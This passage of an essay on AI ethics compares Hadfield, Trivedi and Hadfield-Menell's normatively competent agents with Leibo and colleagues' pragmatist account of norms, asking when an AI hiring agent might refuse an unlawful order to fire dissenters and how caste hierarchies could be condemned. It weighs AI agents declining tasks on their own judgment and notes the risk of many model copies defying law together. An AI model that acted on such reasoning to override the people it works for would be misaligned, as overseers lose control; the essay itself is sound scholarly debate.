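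Another reply is that a competent agent can challenge a rule openly. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge from a mistake, and they consider ordinary people's refusal to carry out unlawful orders an important protection for democracy. In their example, a government tells private employers to fire anyone who opposes decrees that the legislature never approved. A hiring agent that only compared penalties would fire them if the government could hurt the company more than its customers and business partners could.

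To refuse, the agent would have to care whether the penalty was deserved. In summarizing their approach, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe agents that both avoid and take part in "(fair) punishment", but their formal definition of competence has no term for fairness. They also don't want AI agents to act on their own political views. This is sensible, because millions of copies of one model all defying the same law would be the kind of dominant party that Leibo and colleagues fear. Under this restriction, the agent would usually only raise the problem or decline the task, and a person would have to challenge the rule.

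Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by calling their view "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". They still accept, on practical grounds, a general condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. This rebuts the claim that their view permits anything, because someone can firmly oppose torture without a theory of why it is wrong everywhere.

The reply works less well for cruelty that causes no conflict. Leibo and colleagues themselves mention that societies with caste systems understand fairness as upholding an established hierarchy. Such a hierarchy could be very stable if the people at the bottom were too frightened to resist. Leibo and colleagues say they want people to flourish as well as live in peace, and that some principles exist to protect pluralism. Either aim could justify condemning the hierarchy, but only if the people at the bottom count as much as everyone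 else. That is close to the standard of equal worth that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell adopt, and neither group derives it from an account of how norms work.
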